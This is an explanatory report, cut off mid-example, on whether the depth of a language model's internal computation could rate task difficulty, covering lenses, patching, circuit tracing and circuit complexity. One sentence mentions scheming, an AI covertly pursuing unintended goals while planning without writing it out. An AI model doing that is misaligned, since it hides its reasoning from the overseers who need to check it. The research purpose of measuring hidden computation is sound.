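# Should the depth of internal computation be used to rate how hard a task is for AI?

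## What rating a task by internal depth would mean

The internal depth of a language model's answer is the number of computing steps inside the model that the answer depends on, where each step needs the result of the one before. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, have methods for estimating this number. People who write tests for AI systems need to know how hard a question is. If they rated tasks by internal depth, a question would count as harder the more of these steps its answer depended on.

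If Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. A longer puzzle has more links: Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. Juan is Kenneth's grandson, but most readers will have to go back over the names to work that out. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave language models stories of this kind, each ending in an unfinished sentence that the model had to complete with a single word. A person takes more steps to work out Juan's relationship than Elizabeth's. It is less obvious whether a model does too, because of the way these models compute.

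### From text to answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, for example from the first mention of John to the second. The other part, a feedforward network, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what is already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole operation as a sum:

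h(next layer) = h(this layer) + attention output + feedforward output

The running list h at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token.

Each layer works on all positions at once, so a large model does a lot of computing in parallel. But within a single pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence.

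A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. If it first writes that Gregory is Kenneth's son, those words become part of the input to the next forward pass, so the bottom layer starts with a result that only the upper layers had before. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is called its chain of thought. Curth and colleagues prevented this by asking for the answer as the very next word, which kept the computation inside one pass.

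Another option is to use looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications in all. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192. Some designs vary the number of loops from token to token. The Universal Transformer of 2018, for example, computes a halting probability after each loop and stops once the running total passes a threshold. In a model like that, counting the loops would show how much computation each question received.

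The largest commercial models are harder to inspect. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had built looping into part of its flagship model, Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this would also be true of a model with no loops and up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

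### Depth required, depth available and depth used

An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every input, so counting the layers that run would give Elizabeth's story and Juan's story the same rating. "More depth" therefore has to mean that more of the layers matter to the answer. Perhaps "daughter" can already be read off halfway through the layers for Elizabeth's story, while "grandson" emerges only several layers later for Juan's.

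Csordás and colleagues explain that a step combining two earlier results has to happen in a later layer than the steps that produced them, so longer chains of steps should extend into later layers. They looked for this pattern in open language models and did not find it. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found something similar in tabular foundation models, which make predictions from the rows of a table. Every input went through the same network, but on harder tasks the prediction stopped changing at a later layer, on average. The paper measured a task's difficulty by the model's own accuracy, rescaled so that a perfect score gives 0 and pure guessing gives 1. The result therefore links later settling with lower accuracy in the same model, but does not show whether the tasks themselves required more steps.

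That gap is easy to miss because "depth" can describe the problem, the model, or what the model does with the problem. In Juan's story, these three depths have different values.

Required depth is a property of the problem, namely the fewest sequential steps in which a circuit of reasonable size can solve it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) borrows this idea from complexity theory, where a circuit is a network of simple gates. Within that size, the circuit can do any amount of work in parallel. The size limit excludes a giant table of every possible question and its answer, which would need very little depth.

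Suppose one step can merge two neighbouring family relations into one. Merging Juan's five relations from left to right then takes four steps, but a circuit that merges pairs in parallel needs only three. In the first step, it works out both that Gregory is Kenneth's son and that Adrian is Gregory's son. In the second, it works out that Adrian is Kenneth's grandson, and in the third, that Juan is too. Elizabeth's story needs one step, and neither calculation involves a model.

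The depth available to a model is the maximum number of sequential steps its architecture allows between one readable token and the next. This is roughly 22 layers for a plain 22-layer model and 44 if the model loops through them twice, regardless of the input. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) write in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that developers can calculate a version of this number before training begins. A chain of thought doesn't change it, because the count restarts at every written token.

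A forward pass has a fixed depth, but the depth a problem requires can grow with its length. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) gives the example of tracking a chess game, where each board position depends on the one before. According to the paper, n moves require n sequential updates, so a long enough game needs more depth than any fixed number of layers can provide.

Depth used is the number of sequential steps that the model's answer depends on for one particular input. It can never exceed the depth available, but it can easily fall below the depth required. A model might have learned in training that long family stories about men often end in "grandson", and get Juan right without following the chain. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in school mathematics, where a model that has seen three problems of some type may have to reason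 through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may just complete a familiar pattern. Depth used can also exceed the depth required, if a model spreads one simple merge over several layers. It therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

### The case for the proposal

Accuracy shows whether a model fails but very little about why. This is Nwadike and colleagues' main complaint about reasoning benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. That average doesn't help predict which problems the model will get wrong, even when one is known to be very easy and another very hard. A depth rating would at least suggest that the model failed because the problem needs more consecutive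 steps than the model can take.

Failure rates also reflect both the depth of reasoning a task requires and the number of chances it gives for error. Zhou and colleagues imagine an exercise made of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right. Models will fail it more often than a single addition, because each sum adds a small chance of error. But they can do the ten sums in parallel, so the exercise requires no more depth than one addition.

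Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, show that this distinction matters in practice, at least for AI agents that operate a computer through text commands. They separate a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing the next command. To estimate depth, they told the agent how many turns it had and looked for the smallest limit under which it still succeeded. Across 734 tasks from six datasets, depth helped predict difficulty even after accounting for work, while the number of turns a model took without a limit did not. This is encouraging for internal depth, but only by analogy, because each turn contains many forward passes.

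Rating tasks by depth could also help when benchmarks become too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that scores no longer separate the models well. Once every model answers both the Elizabeth and Juan questions correctly, the two questions look equally easy when judged by accuracy, but the depth used might still differ between them.

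Comparing models' written transcripts is an alternative to measuring their internal computation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took only questions that models had answered correctly and had an AI judge compare the transcripts in pairs. The comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used scores alone. This method requires no access to a model's internals, but it does require a transcript, and a one-word answer leaves almost nothing to compare. Internal measurements have the most to add when little is written down, which also matters for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and might do some of its planning without writing it out.

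A rating based on internal depth might be available before anyone knows how often models fail at a task. Researchers can sometimes work out the depth a task requires from the problem itself, and they can work out the depth a model has available from its architecture. Measuring the depth a model uses takes more work, because they have to run the model and record its internal states, but they can see when an answer settles without knowing whether it is right.

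### Depth of thought

The closest existing proposal measures difficulty by counting written reasoning steps. Jung and Jung (2025), in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, want to train models on easy examples before hard ones, which requires sorting millions of examples by difficulty. They call the number of reasoning steps behind an answer its "depth of thought" and treat it as the core definition of cognitive complexity. To measure it, they would have a strong teacher model solve each problem in numbered steps and count the steps.

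The paper hypothesizes that the count correlates with conventional difficulty, that training in order of the count works better than training in order of length or an AI judge's scores, and that different teachers give similar counts. It describes how to test these hypotheses but reports no results.

One objection to counting the steps in a teacher's chain is that the teacher may write a long chain for a simple problem. Jung and Jung reply that this would be a failure of the teacher or the prompt, since a proper chain contains only the necessary steps. But then someone has to know how many steps are necessary, which is what the count was supposed to measure.

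Written steps are also a poor guide to internal ones. A teacher model that explains Juan's place in the family in four lines runs all its layers for every token of those lines, while another model may write nothing and get the answer in one pass. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines difficulty as the length of the shortest opening part of a model's own reasoning that is enough for a correct answer. The value is zero for a model that needs no written reasoning, and the paper states explicitly that this kind of difficulty depends on the model.

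A task's complexity also depends on more than the number of steps. *Critical Thinking* (2025) distinguishes the minimum number of steps from the number of different states a solver has to tell apart. In a puzzle about people swapping objects, the number of steps depends on the swaps and the number of states depends on the objects, so even a perfect measure of depth would cover only the swaps.

### What a good rating would have to do

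A depth rating should agree at least partly with independent measures of difficulty. Three measures that don't require looking inside the model are relational complexity, item difficulty, and the time people need to solve the problem. Relational complexity is the number of variables a solver must relate to each other at once in a single step. Item difficulty, which comes from a statistical method called item response theory, is a question's position on a scale estimated from who answers it correctly. Perfect agreement with one of these measures would be suspicious, or at least make the depth rating pointless, because the other measure is easier to obtain and would be enough. Depth and item difficulty ought to disagree on the ten additions, for example.

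A rating should also predict failures on questions that weren't used to build it. An existing method already does this fairly well. Zhou and colleagues had a language model score questions on 18 written scales, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, and used the scores to predict whether other models would succeed. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, this worked better than predictors built from text embeddings or by fine-tuning a model. Their method needs only the text of the question. Measuring the depth used requires far more access to the model, so a rating based on depth should have to predict failures better than one based on the text alone.

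The rating should also hold across models. Raw layer numbers will not carry over, because layer 20 is near the end of a 22-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. The ranking of questions might carry over. If Juan's story settles later than Elizabeth's in one model but earlier in another, the rating depends more on the model than on the story.

The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Depth has to add information beyond question length and the model's confidence, both of which are much easier to measure. Curth and colleagues used stories without distracting facts, in which each extra relation adds a sentence. This keeps the task simple, but it also means longer chains come with longer texts.

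A subtler problem is that depth may partly reflect the model's confidence. *When Does Depth Help?* also measured how close each input lay to examples with a different correct label. In about 95% of the datasets compared, inputs whose predictions settled early were more clearly separated from the other labels. So an answer can settle late because two options are nearly tied, even if it requires no long chain of reasoning, and the model's output probabilities already show a near tie. A convincing test would compare questions that match in length and confidence and differ only in the number of steps they require.

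## How the steps inside a model are counted

No method counts a model's sequential steps directly. Some methods decode the residual stream layer by layer to find the layer where the answer appears. Others change something inside the model and measure the effect on later computation, which can show whether one part of the computation depends on another. Steps are sequential only if later ones depend on earlier ones, so these interventions come closer to measuring the depth a rating would use, but they take longer and involve more choices that can change the result.

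### Decoding the answer early

The cheapest instrument is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. A language model normally converts only its last residual stream into probabilities. It rescales the vector, then multiplies it by a large grid of numbers called the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operations to an earlier layer:

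probabilities at layer l = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the residual stream at layer l, norm is the rescaling, and W is the unembedding matrix. The last residual stream equals h_l plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens therefore amounts to setting these additions to zero.

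The method takes a prompt and the model's internal states and produces a ranked list of tokens for each layer. In GPT-2, the lists were often nonsense at first, then contained words of roughly the right type, and then better guesses. For a sentence about GPT-3 that broke off at "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive".

To turn these lists into a depth rating, a researcher can look for the settling layer, after which the top token no longer changes. Suppose a six-layer model reads the stories about Elizabeth and Juan, and the logit lens gives these (invented) top tokens:

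| Layer | Elizabeth's story | Juan's story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the |
| 2 | sister | brother |
| 3 | daughter | grandson |
| 4 | daughter | son |
| 5 | daughter | grandson |
| 6 | daughter | grandson |

Elizabeth's answer settles at layer 3 and Juan's at layer 5. For Juan, "grandson" is first on top at layer 3, but that doesn't count because "son" replaces it at layer 4. This method doesn't need an answer key, because it uses the model's final answer whether or not it is correct. If the model had ended on "nephew", the settling layer would be the one from which "nephew" stayed on top.

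The result is a layer number, not a step count. Juan's answer settles two layers later than Elizabeth's, but the difference could be a single extra step spread over two layers.

Depth can also be measured by tracking something other than the top token. Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's whole decoded distribution with the final one, and counted how many of the top five tokens the two shared. Curth and colleagues tracked the total probability of 14 family words, and checked whether the correct word ranked first among all tokens and among those 14. In every model they tested, family words became very likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Family words can therefore become likely well before the correct one ranks first, so the measured depth depends on which of these two events is used.

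### When the lens doesn't fit the layer

The logit lens relies on middle layers storing information in the format the output layer uses. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. The model would use the same depth, but the logit lens would produce nonsense. Ordinary training makes this less likely because each layer adds to the existing vector, which tends to preserve the format, and a penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few large ones.

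Belrose and colleagues could not get plausible early predictions from BLOOM or GPT-Neo, two families of open models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token. The researchers also found a systematic bias towards certain words. In one GPT-Neo model, the average decoded distribution differed from the average real output by four to five bits at most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by less than a hundredth of a bit.

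Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a learned translation for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l and the vector b_l are trained briefly, with the model itself unchanged, so that the decoded distribution matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. Examples that took many training steps to learn also tended to be classified in later layers, which is some evidence that the lens's reading is related to difficulty.

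But switching lenses also changes the depth reading. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced where a model assembles one kind of completion. The relevant activity appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with the tuned lens. The shift varied with depth, because the tuned lens helped in the middle of the network, while the deepest layers were already readable. Switching lenses could therefore change the measured depth of an answer that settles halfway up but not of one that settles late, which would change the gap between an easy question and a hard one. A constant shift wouldn't matter much for a rating, because the order of the questions would stay the same.

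The tuned lens can also detect an answer too early. It is trained to match the model's final output, so it can learn to predict what later layers will produce. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that on questions with an unstated intermediate result, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains that a map fitted this way picks up whatever usually follows from the current state. If a vector represents Michael Jordan, "basketball" is a good guess for the output even before any layer has retrieved the sport. Curth and colleagues kept to the logit lens for a similar reason. They wanted to know how close each layer was to a readable answer, not what its state would later become.

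Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the final residual stream, at the same token position and at later ones. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gives a matrix J_l for each layer, and the decoding formula becomes softmax(W · norm(J_l · h_l)). The result is a list of words that the current state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

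When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, this lens showed the intermediate results in order. With the layers rescaled to run from 0 to 100, 21 reached the top of the list at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Swapping internal states between prompts confirmed that each number affected the answer at these depths.

This comes close to observing the steps directly, but it also shows that the number of layers is a poor measure of the number of steps. The first sum took about 70 layers to reach first place in the list, and the multiplication took only about eight more. All three numbers had risen through the list together in the middle layers, so a looser criterion than first place would separate them less clearly. The review adds that the paper plots only a sample of the layers, which may make the boundaries look sharper than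 they are.

The Jacobian lens works better on some models than on others. The review's author replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on the much smaller GPT-2, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

### A decodable answer is not a finished computation

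Suppose "daughter" tops the list at layer 3. The model would have answered "daughter" if it had stopped there, but the later layers don't necessarily use this result. They might compute the answer in some other way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes more generally that the logit lens is correlational, because it doesn't test what the decoded tokens do in the model's computation.

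Information can be readable from a model's internal states many layers before the model uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a model infers the expertise of the person it is talking to. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from internal states. The probe worked best at layer 8, but changing the model's state there had no effect on its behaviour. The same change began to affect behaviour only near layer 36. The study used few text samples, so the exact layers are uncertain, but an error of a few layers would not close the 28-layer gap.

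A model can also be steered toward an answer many layers before the logit lens detects it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used function vectors, which make a model perform a task when a researcher adds them to the residual stream. In one version of Llama, Meta's open model, a vector for naming a country's capital worked best at around layer 5, but the logit lens didn't pick up the capital until layer 30. The paper suggests that the vector represents a process the model needs many layers to carry out, which would be real depth. But the capital may have been there much earlier in a format the logit lens can't decode, and the lens by itself isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

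*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, the states at the objects' positions revealed the count very accurately, but replacing them no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count. For this reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) combines logit lens readings of looped transformers with interventions on the same states. A depth rating would need the same check, at least on a sample of its questions.

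### Late answers that took little reasoning

An answer can also settle late for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the question. In one example from *interpreting GPT*, a text says what people mean when they say "plasma", then starts a second sentence with the same phrase. GPT-2 only has to repeat the word, and it does so correctly, but "plasma" doesn't become its top-ranked candidate until the very last layers. A rating based on the settling layer would put this simple copying task among the hardest questions.

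Formatting can have the same effect. In the longest stories Curth and colleagues used for this test, which had ten relations, the model Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the correct answer first up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers. This fell to 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank like those in fill-in exercises. The researchers think this may be partly because the model's later training taught it to expect a chat format, which they didn't use. If a blank similarly replaced "grandson" at layer 6 in the six-layer example, Juan's settling layer would rise from 5 to 6 without any extra reasoning.

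The last layers may also adjust the model's confidence. In almost all the models Curth and colleagues tested, the probability of family words dipped near the end, and the distribution widened after narrowing in earlier layers. They suggest that this may improve calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If "son" and "grandson" are almost tied, a small adjustment can swap their order and move the settling layer to the end of the network.

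The Anthropic paper found a related change in what the last few layers do. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence, the Jacobian lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, then switched at the end to "edly", which the model was about to write to complete the word "crookedly". Those last layers may have more to do with producing the next token than with solving the problem.

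Some of this is avoidable. For example, Curth and colleagues compare only the 14 family words, which removes the blank line because a blank isn't one of the options. But this method requires a short list of possible answers, which most questions outside multiple-choice tests don't have. It also doesn't help with near ties.

### Skipping layers and erasing tokens

The most direct way to find out whether a layer matters is to remove it. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They then ran the same prompt again with one layer skipped, so that the next layer received its predecessor's input unchanged. For each later layer, they compared what it added to the residual stream in the two runs:

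effect = size of the change in the layer's contribution / size of its original contribution

The effect is 0 if the later layer's contribution did not change, and 1 if it changed by an amount as large as the contribution itself. The paper also measured the change in the model's output probabilities.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what the layers after it did, but it changed the output about as much as skipping one in the first half. The late layers therefore seem to make important contributions that hardly depend on one another.

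Whether layers use each other's results affects how depth should be counted. Ten layers form a chain of ten steps if each uses the result of the one before, but if each adjusts the final probabilities independently, they could in principle run in parallel as one step. Counting every layer whose removal changes the answer would give ten in both cases, while counting the longest chain of dependent layers would give ten in the first case and one in the second.

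In a variation, the researchers skipped a layer only for the earlier part of the text and measured the effect on later tokens. For most layers in the second half of the model, this made almost no difference, so those layers were probably not producing intermediate results for later tokens to use. The logit lens supported this reading, since its predictions began to converge on the final output at about the same depth where the layers stopped influencing later tokens.

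Another test removes the information specific to one token by replacing the residual stream at its position in a chosen layer with an average taken over many texts. If the answer changes, the model still needed that information at that layer. In a step-by-step calculation, the numbers for the last step should matter until a later layer than those for the first. In an arithmetic example on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, then stopped mattering together. The result was less clear for a question combining two facts.

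Removal experiments can err in both directions. A network can contain backup routes, so a layer that normally does a step may appear unimportant because another part of the model takes over when it is removed. Skipping a layer also creates internal states that did not occur in training, and some of the damage may come from that. The main experiments used only ten mathematics problems and took the largest effect across all token positions and prompts. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally, but one unusual token can then determine the result. This makes the method better for describing a whole model than for rating single questions.

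### Swapping states between two prompts

Causal patching avoids some of the damage by replacing an internal state with a realistic one from a similar prompt. Curth and colleagues started with stories in which every relation was "brother" or "sister", then changed one word. For example, changing a "brother" in the middle of the chain to "father" changed the correct answer from "brother" to "uncle".

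They ran both versions and recorded the states. Next, they ran the changed story again, but at one layer and one token position they put back the state from the original. If the model returned to its original answer, that state carried the information that made the difference. They measured this with a recovery score:

recovery = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. Suppose D is 4 for the original story and −2 for the changed one. If the patch raises D from −2 to 1, it restores 3 of the 6 points of difference, so the recovery score is 0.5. Negative recovery scores count as zero.

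Repeating the patching at every layer shows when information moves. Before the first layer, the two stories differ only at the changed word, so patching that position fully restores the original answer. After the last layer, patching the final position does the same, because the model computes its answer from that position. In a six-layer model, patching the word "father" might give full recovery up to layer 3 and almost none from layer 4, while patching the final position would do the opposite. That would mean the information moved from "father" to the final position around layer 4. Recovery at a position between the two would show that the information passed through it.

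High recovery at the changed word, however, could mean either that the information has not moved yet or that it is copied directly from there to the final position in a later layer. Knowing where information is also does not show what the model does with it. Information that reaches the final position at layer 4 could go straight into the answer or go through three more steps first.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires one run for every combination of changed relation, token position and layer. A story with five relations and 40 tokens in a 32-layer model would need 6,400 runs. Curth and colleagues therefore used at most 30 stories per setting, and included only those in which changing the word changed the model's answer. This excluded stories in which the model guessed without using the changed word. The reported depths cover only cases in which the model's answer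 depended on the chain, and a benchmark would contain many others.

Researchers can also swap a single concept and leave the rest of the state alone. In the Anthropic paper, researchers gave Claude models the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" never appears in it, but the Jacobian lens detected the word in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged the spider component for an ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swapping the unstated concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

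The "spider" component might already contain some of "8", in which case there would be only one step. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. If both swaps acted on the same information, they should work at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which is good evidence that the model identified the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. The comparison covered only the trials in which the swap worked, so it doesn't show how the model answered the remaining questions.

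### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is the subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. If researchers know the circuit and how its components connect, they can define depth used as the length of the longest causal path from the input to the answer. This measure comes closest to the definition of sequential steps, because components that work in parallel don't lengthen the path.

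Automated methods treat the model as a network of attention heads and feedforward layers, and estimate how much each connection contributes to the task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, kept the strongest connections and searched for the smallest circuit that still achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance. To test a circuit, researchers disrupt everything outside it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, express the result as a faithfulness score:

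faithfulness = (circuit's performance − baseline) / (full model's performance − baseline)

The baseline is the performance when the circuit is disrupted along with the rest of the model. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

Attribution graphs divide the model more finely. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for a model's feedforward layers. The substitute has millions of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at once. For a given prompt, the researchers keep the model's attention patterns fixed and add correction terms for the substitute's errors, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The graph can have millions of connections, so they prune it to the parts that most influence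 the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path in the graph runs from Dallas features to Texas features, and then to features that promote the word "Austin". A second path runs from the word "capital" to features for naming a capital, and joins the first at "Austin".

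The researchers tested the graph by intervening in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, as the graph predicted. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer.

The depth is still ambiguous because the model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The longer path has two steps, Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, while the shortcut has one, and both contribute to the answer. The swap to California shows that the longer path can change the answer, which supports a rating of two. For a more familiar city, the shortcut might be strong enough that the longer path makes no difference, and counting its steps would then overstate the depth used.

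This is also one of the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A benchmark rated this way would have no rating for most of its questions, and the unrated questions would probably not be a random sample.

Fixed attention patterns are one reason for the failures. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows where it copied the letter from, but not how it identified that as the right place. Ameisen and colleagues say the method "skips over" the interesting part. The path leaves out any steps that determine where the model attends, so it is too short.

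Long paths are the least reliable part of these graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the substitute model and the real model in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A depth rating relies on the accuracy of the longest paths, where errors have the most layers over which to accumulate.

### Why component counts are unstable

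The number of components in a circuit is an unreliable measure of complexity because it depends heavily on how much the researchers prune. Using the same model and the same acronym-completion prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a graph of 236 nodes with the least pruning, 55 with the default setting and 27 with the most pruning. Pruning can also change path length, since removing one node from the middle of the longest chain breaks it.

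The count also depends on what qualifies as one component. In the same paper's Copenhagen example, the model completes an analogy that starts with Zagreb and Croatia. When each layer had its own features, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. When features could act on several layers at once, all seven collapsed into features at layer 1. For one prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path length was 3.7 in the graph with separate features for each layer and 2.3 in the graph with shared features.

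There is a case for both numbers. The seven features form a chain because they depend on one another, but the chain only strengthens the signal for Copenhagen, so someone rating reasoning would probably want to count it as one step. However, Ameisen and colleagues warn that merging the features hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, and this loop may be part of how the real model gets its answer.

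Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models had larger circuits for the same simple tasks, such as working out who received a drink from whom, so rating difficulty by circuit size would make the same question count as harder for a larger model. Circuit size could also change considerably during training while the underlying algorithm stayed the same.

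Different versions of a task can also have different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote variants that kept the task but changed the sentence structure, the subject matter or the number of items, and found a circuit for each. They then tested whether each circuit worked on the other variants. Of 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and seven in neither. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a certain box contained. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

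The 86 one-way pairs are hard to interpret because one circuit might include everything the other needs plus something extra, or the two might overlap only partly. The seven pairs that fail in both directions, about 5% of the total, are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. But even one-way failures are a problem for a rating that assigns a single circuit, and a single depth, to a whole task.

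A circuit with high faithfulness can still be a mixture of circuits for different tasks. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with the box task and searched for one circuit. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, about as good as or better than the circuits found for each task separately, and it consisted mostly of parts from those two circuits. The longest path through a circuit like this could run through components that the model never uses together on a single question.

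Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the opposite problem, that different circuits can do the same thing. They used a copying task where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. Yet the circuits worked on each other's tokens, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of them achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Counting components would have made copying rare tokens look harder, although there is no reliable evidence that the model computes anything different for them.

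These results are compatible because Rai and colleagues changed the form or content of the questions, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the frequency of the tokens. To check their method, the researchers in the copying study also trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference.

Even repeating the search on tokens of the same frequency produced different circuits that worked equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Anyone rating a question by the longest path through its circuit would have to do the same, then check that the path's length doesn't change between runs.

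## How much depth a problem requires and a model provides

Circuit complexity provides the tools for working out how much depth a problem requires and how much a model has available. This branch of theoretical computer science studies how quickly a computer could solve a problem if it could do any number of operations at the same time.

### Why a fixed stack of layers is a shallow circuit

A circuit consists of gates connected by wires that never loop back, and each gate does one simple operation on its inputs. The number of gates is the circuit's size, and the number of gates on the longest path from input to output is its depth. If each gate takes one second and starts as soon as its inputs arrive, a circuit of depth 5 finishes after five seconds, whether it has ten gates or ten million. Complexity theorists use the term "circuit depth" for the depth that a problem requires.

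The circuit size that theorists consider reasonable depends on the length of the input, n. They usually allow polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For an input of 100 bits, n³ is a million. A table listing the answer for every possible 100-bit input would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Such a table has 2ⁿ entries in general, which eventually exceeds any polynomial limit as n grows.

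The class that matters most for transformers, TC0, contains every problem that polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can solve without the depth growing as the input gets longer. A threshold gate adds up any number of weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. TC0 includes some fairly demanding tasks, such as multiplying two large numbers.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) builds on a series of proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers can't solve anything outside TC0 in a single pass. Attention takes weighted averages over positions in the text, and a feedforward network takes weighted sums at each position. Threshold circuits can do both in a fixed number of steps, as long as the model stores its numbers with limited precision. Each layer therefore corresponds to a slice of circuit with a fixed depth. A longer text makes the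 slices wider but doesn't add more slices. A fixed-depth transformer also stays in TC0 if its width grows polynomially with the length of the text.

### Eight links in three rounds

Following a chain of eight facts can take a depth of much less than eight. For example, suppose there are nine boxes labelled A to I, each containing a note with the label of a box. The note in A names B, the note in B names C, and so on up to I, whose note names I itself. The task is to find where the trail from A leads after eight links.

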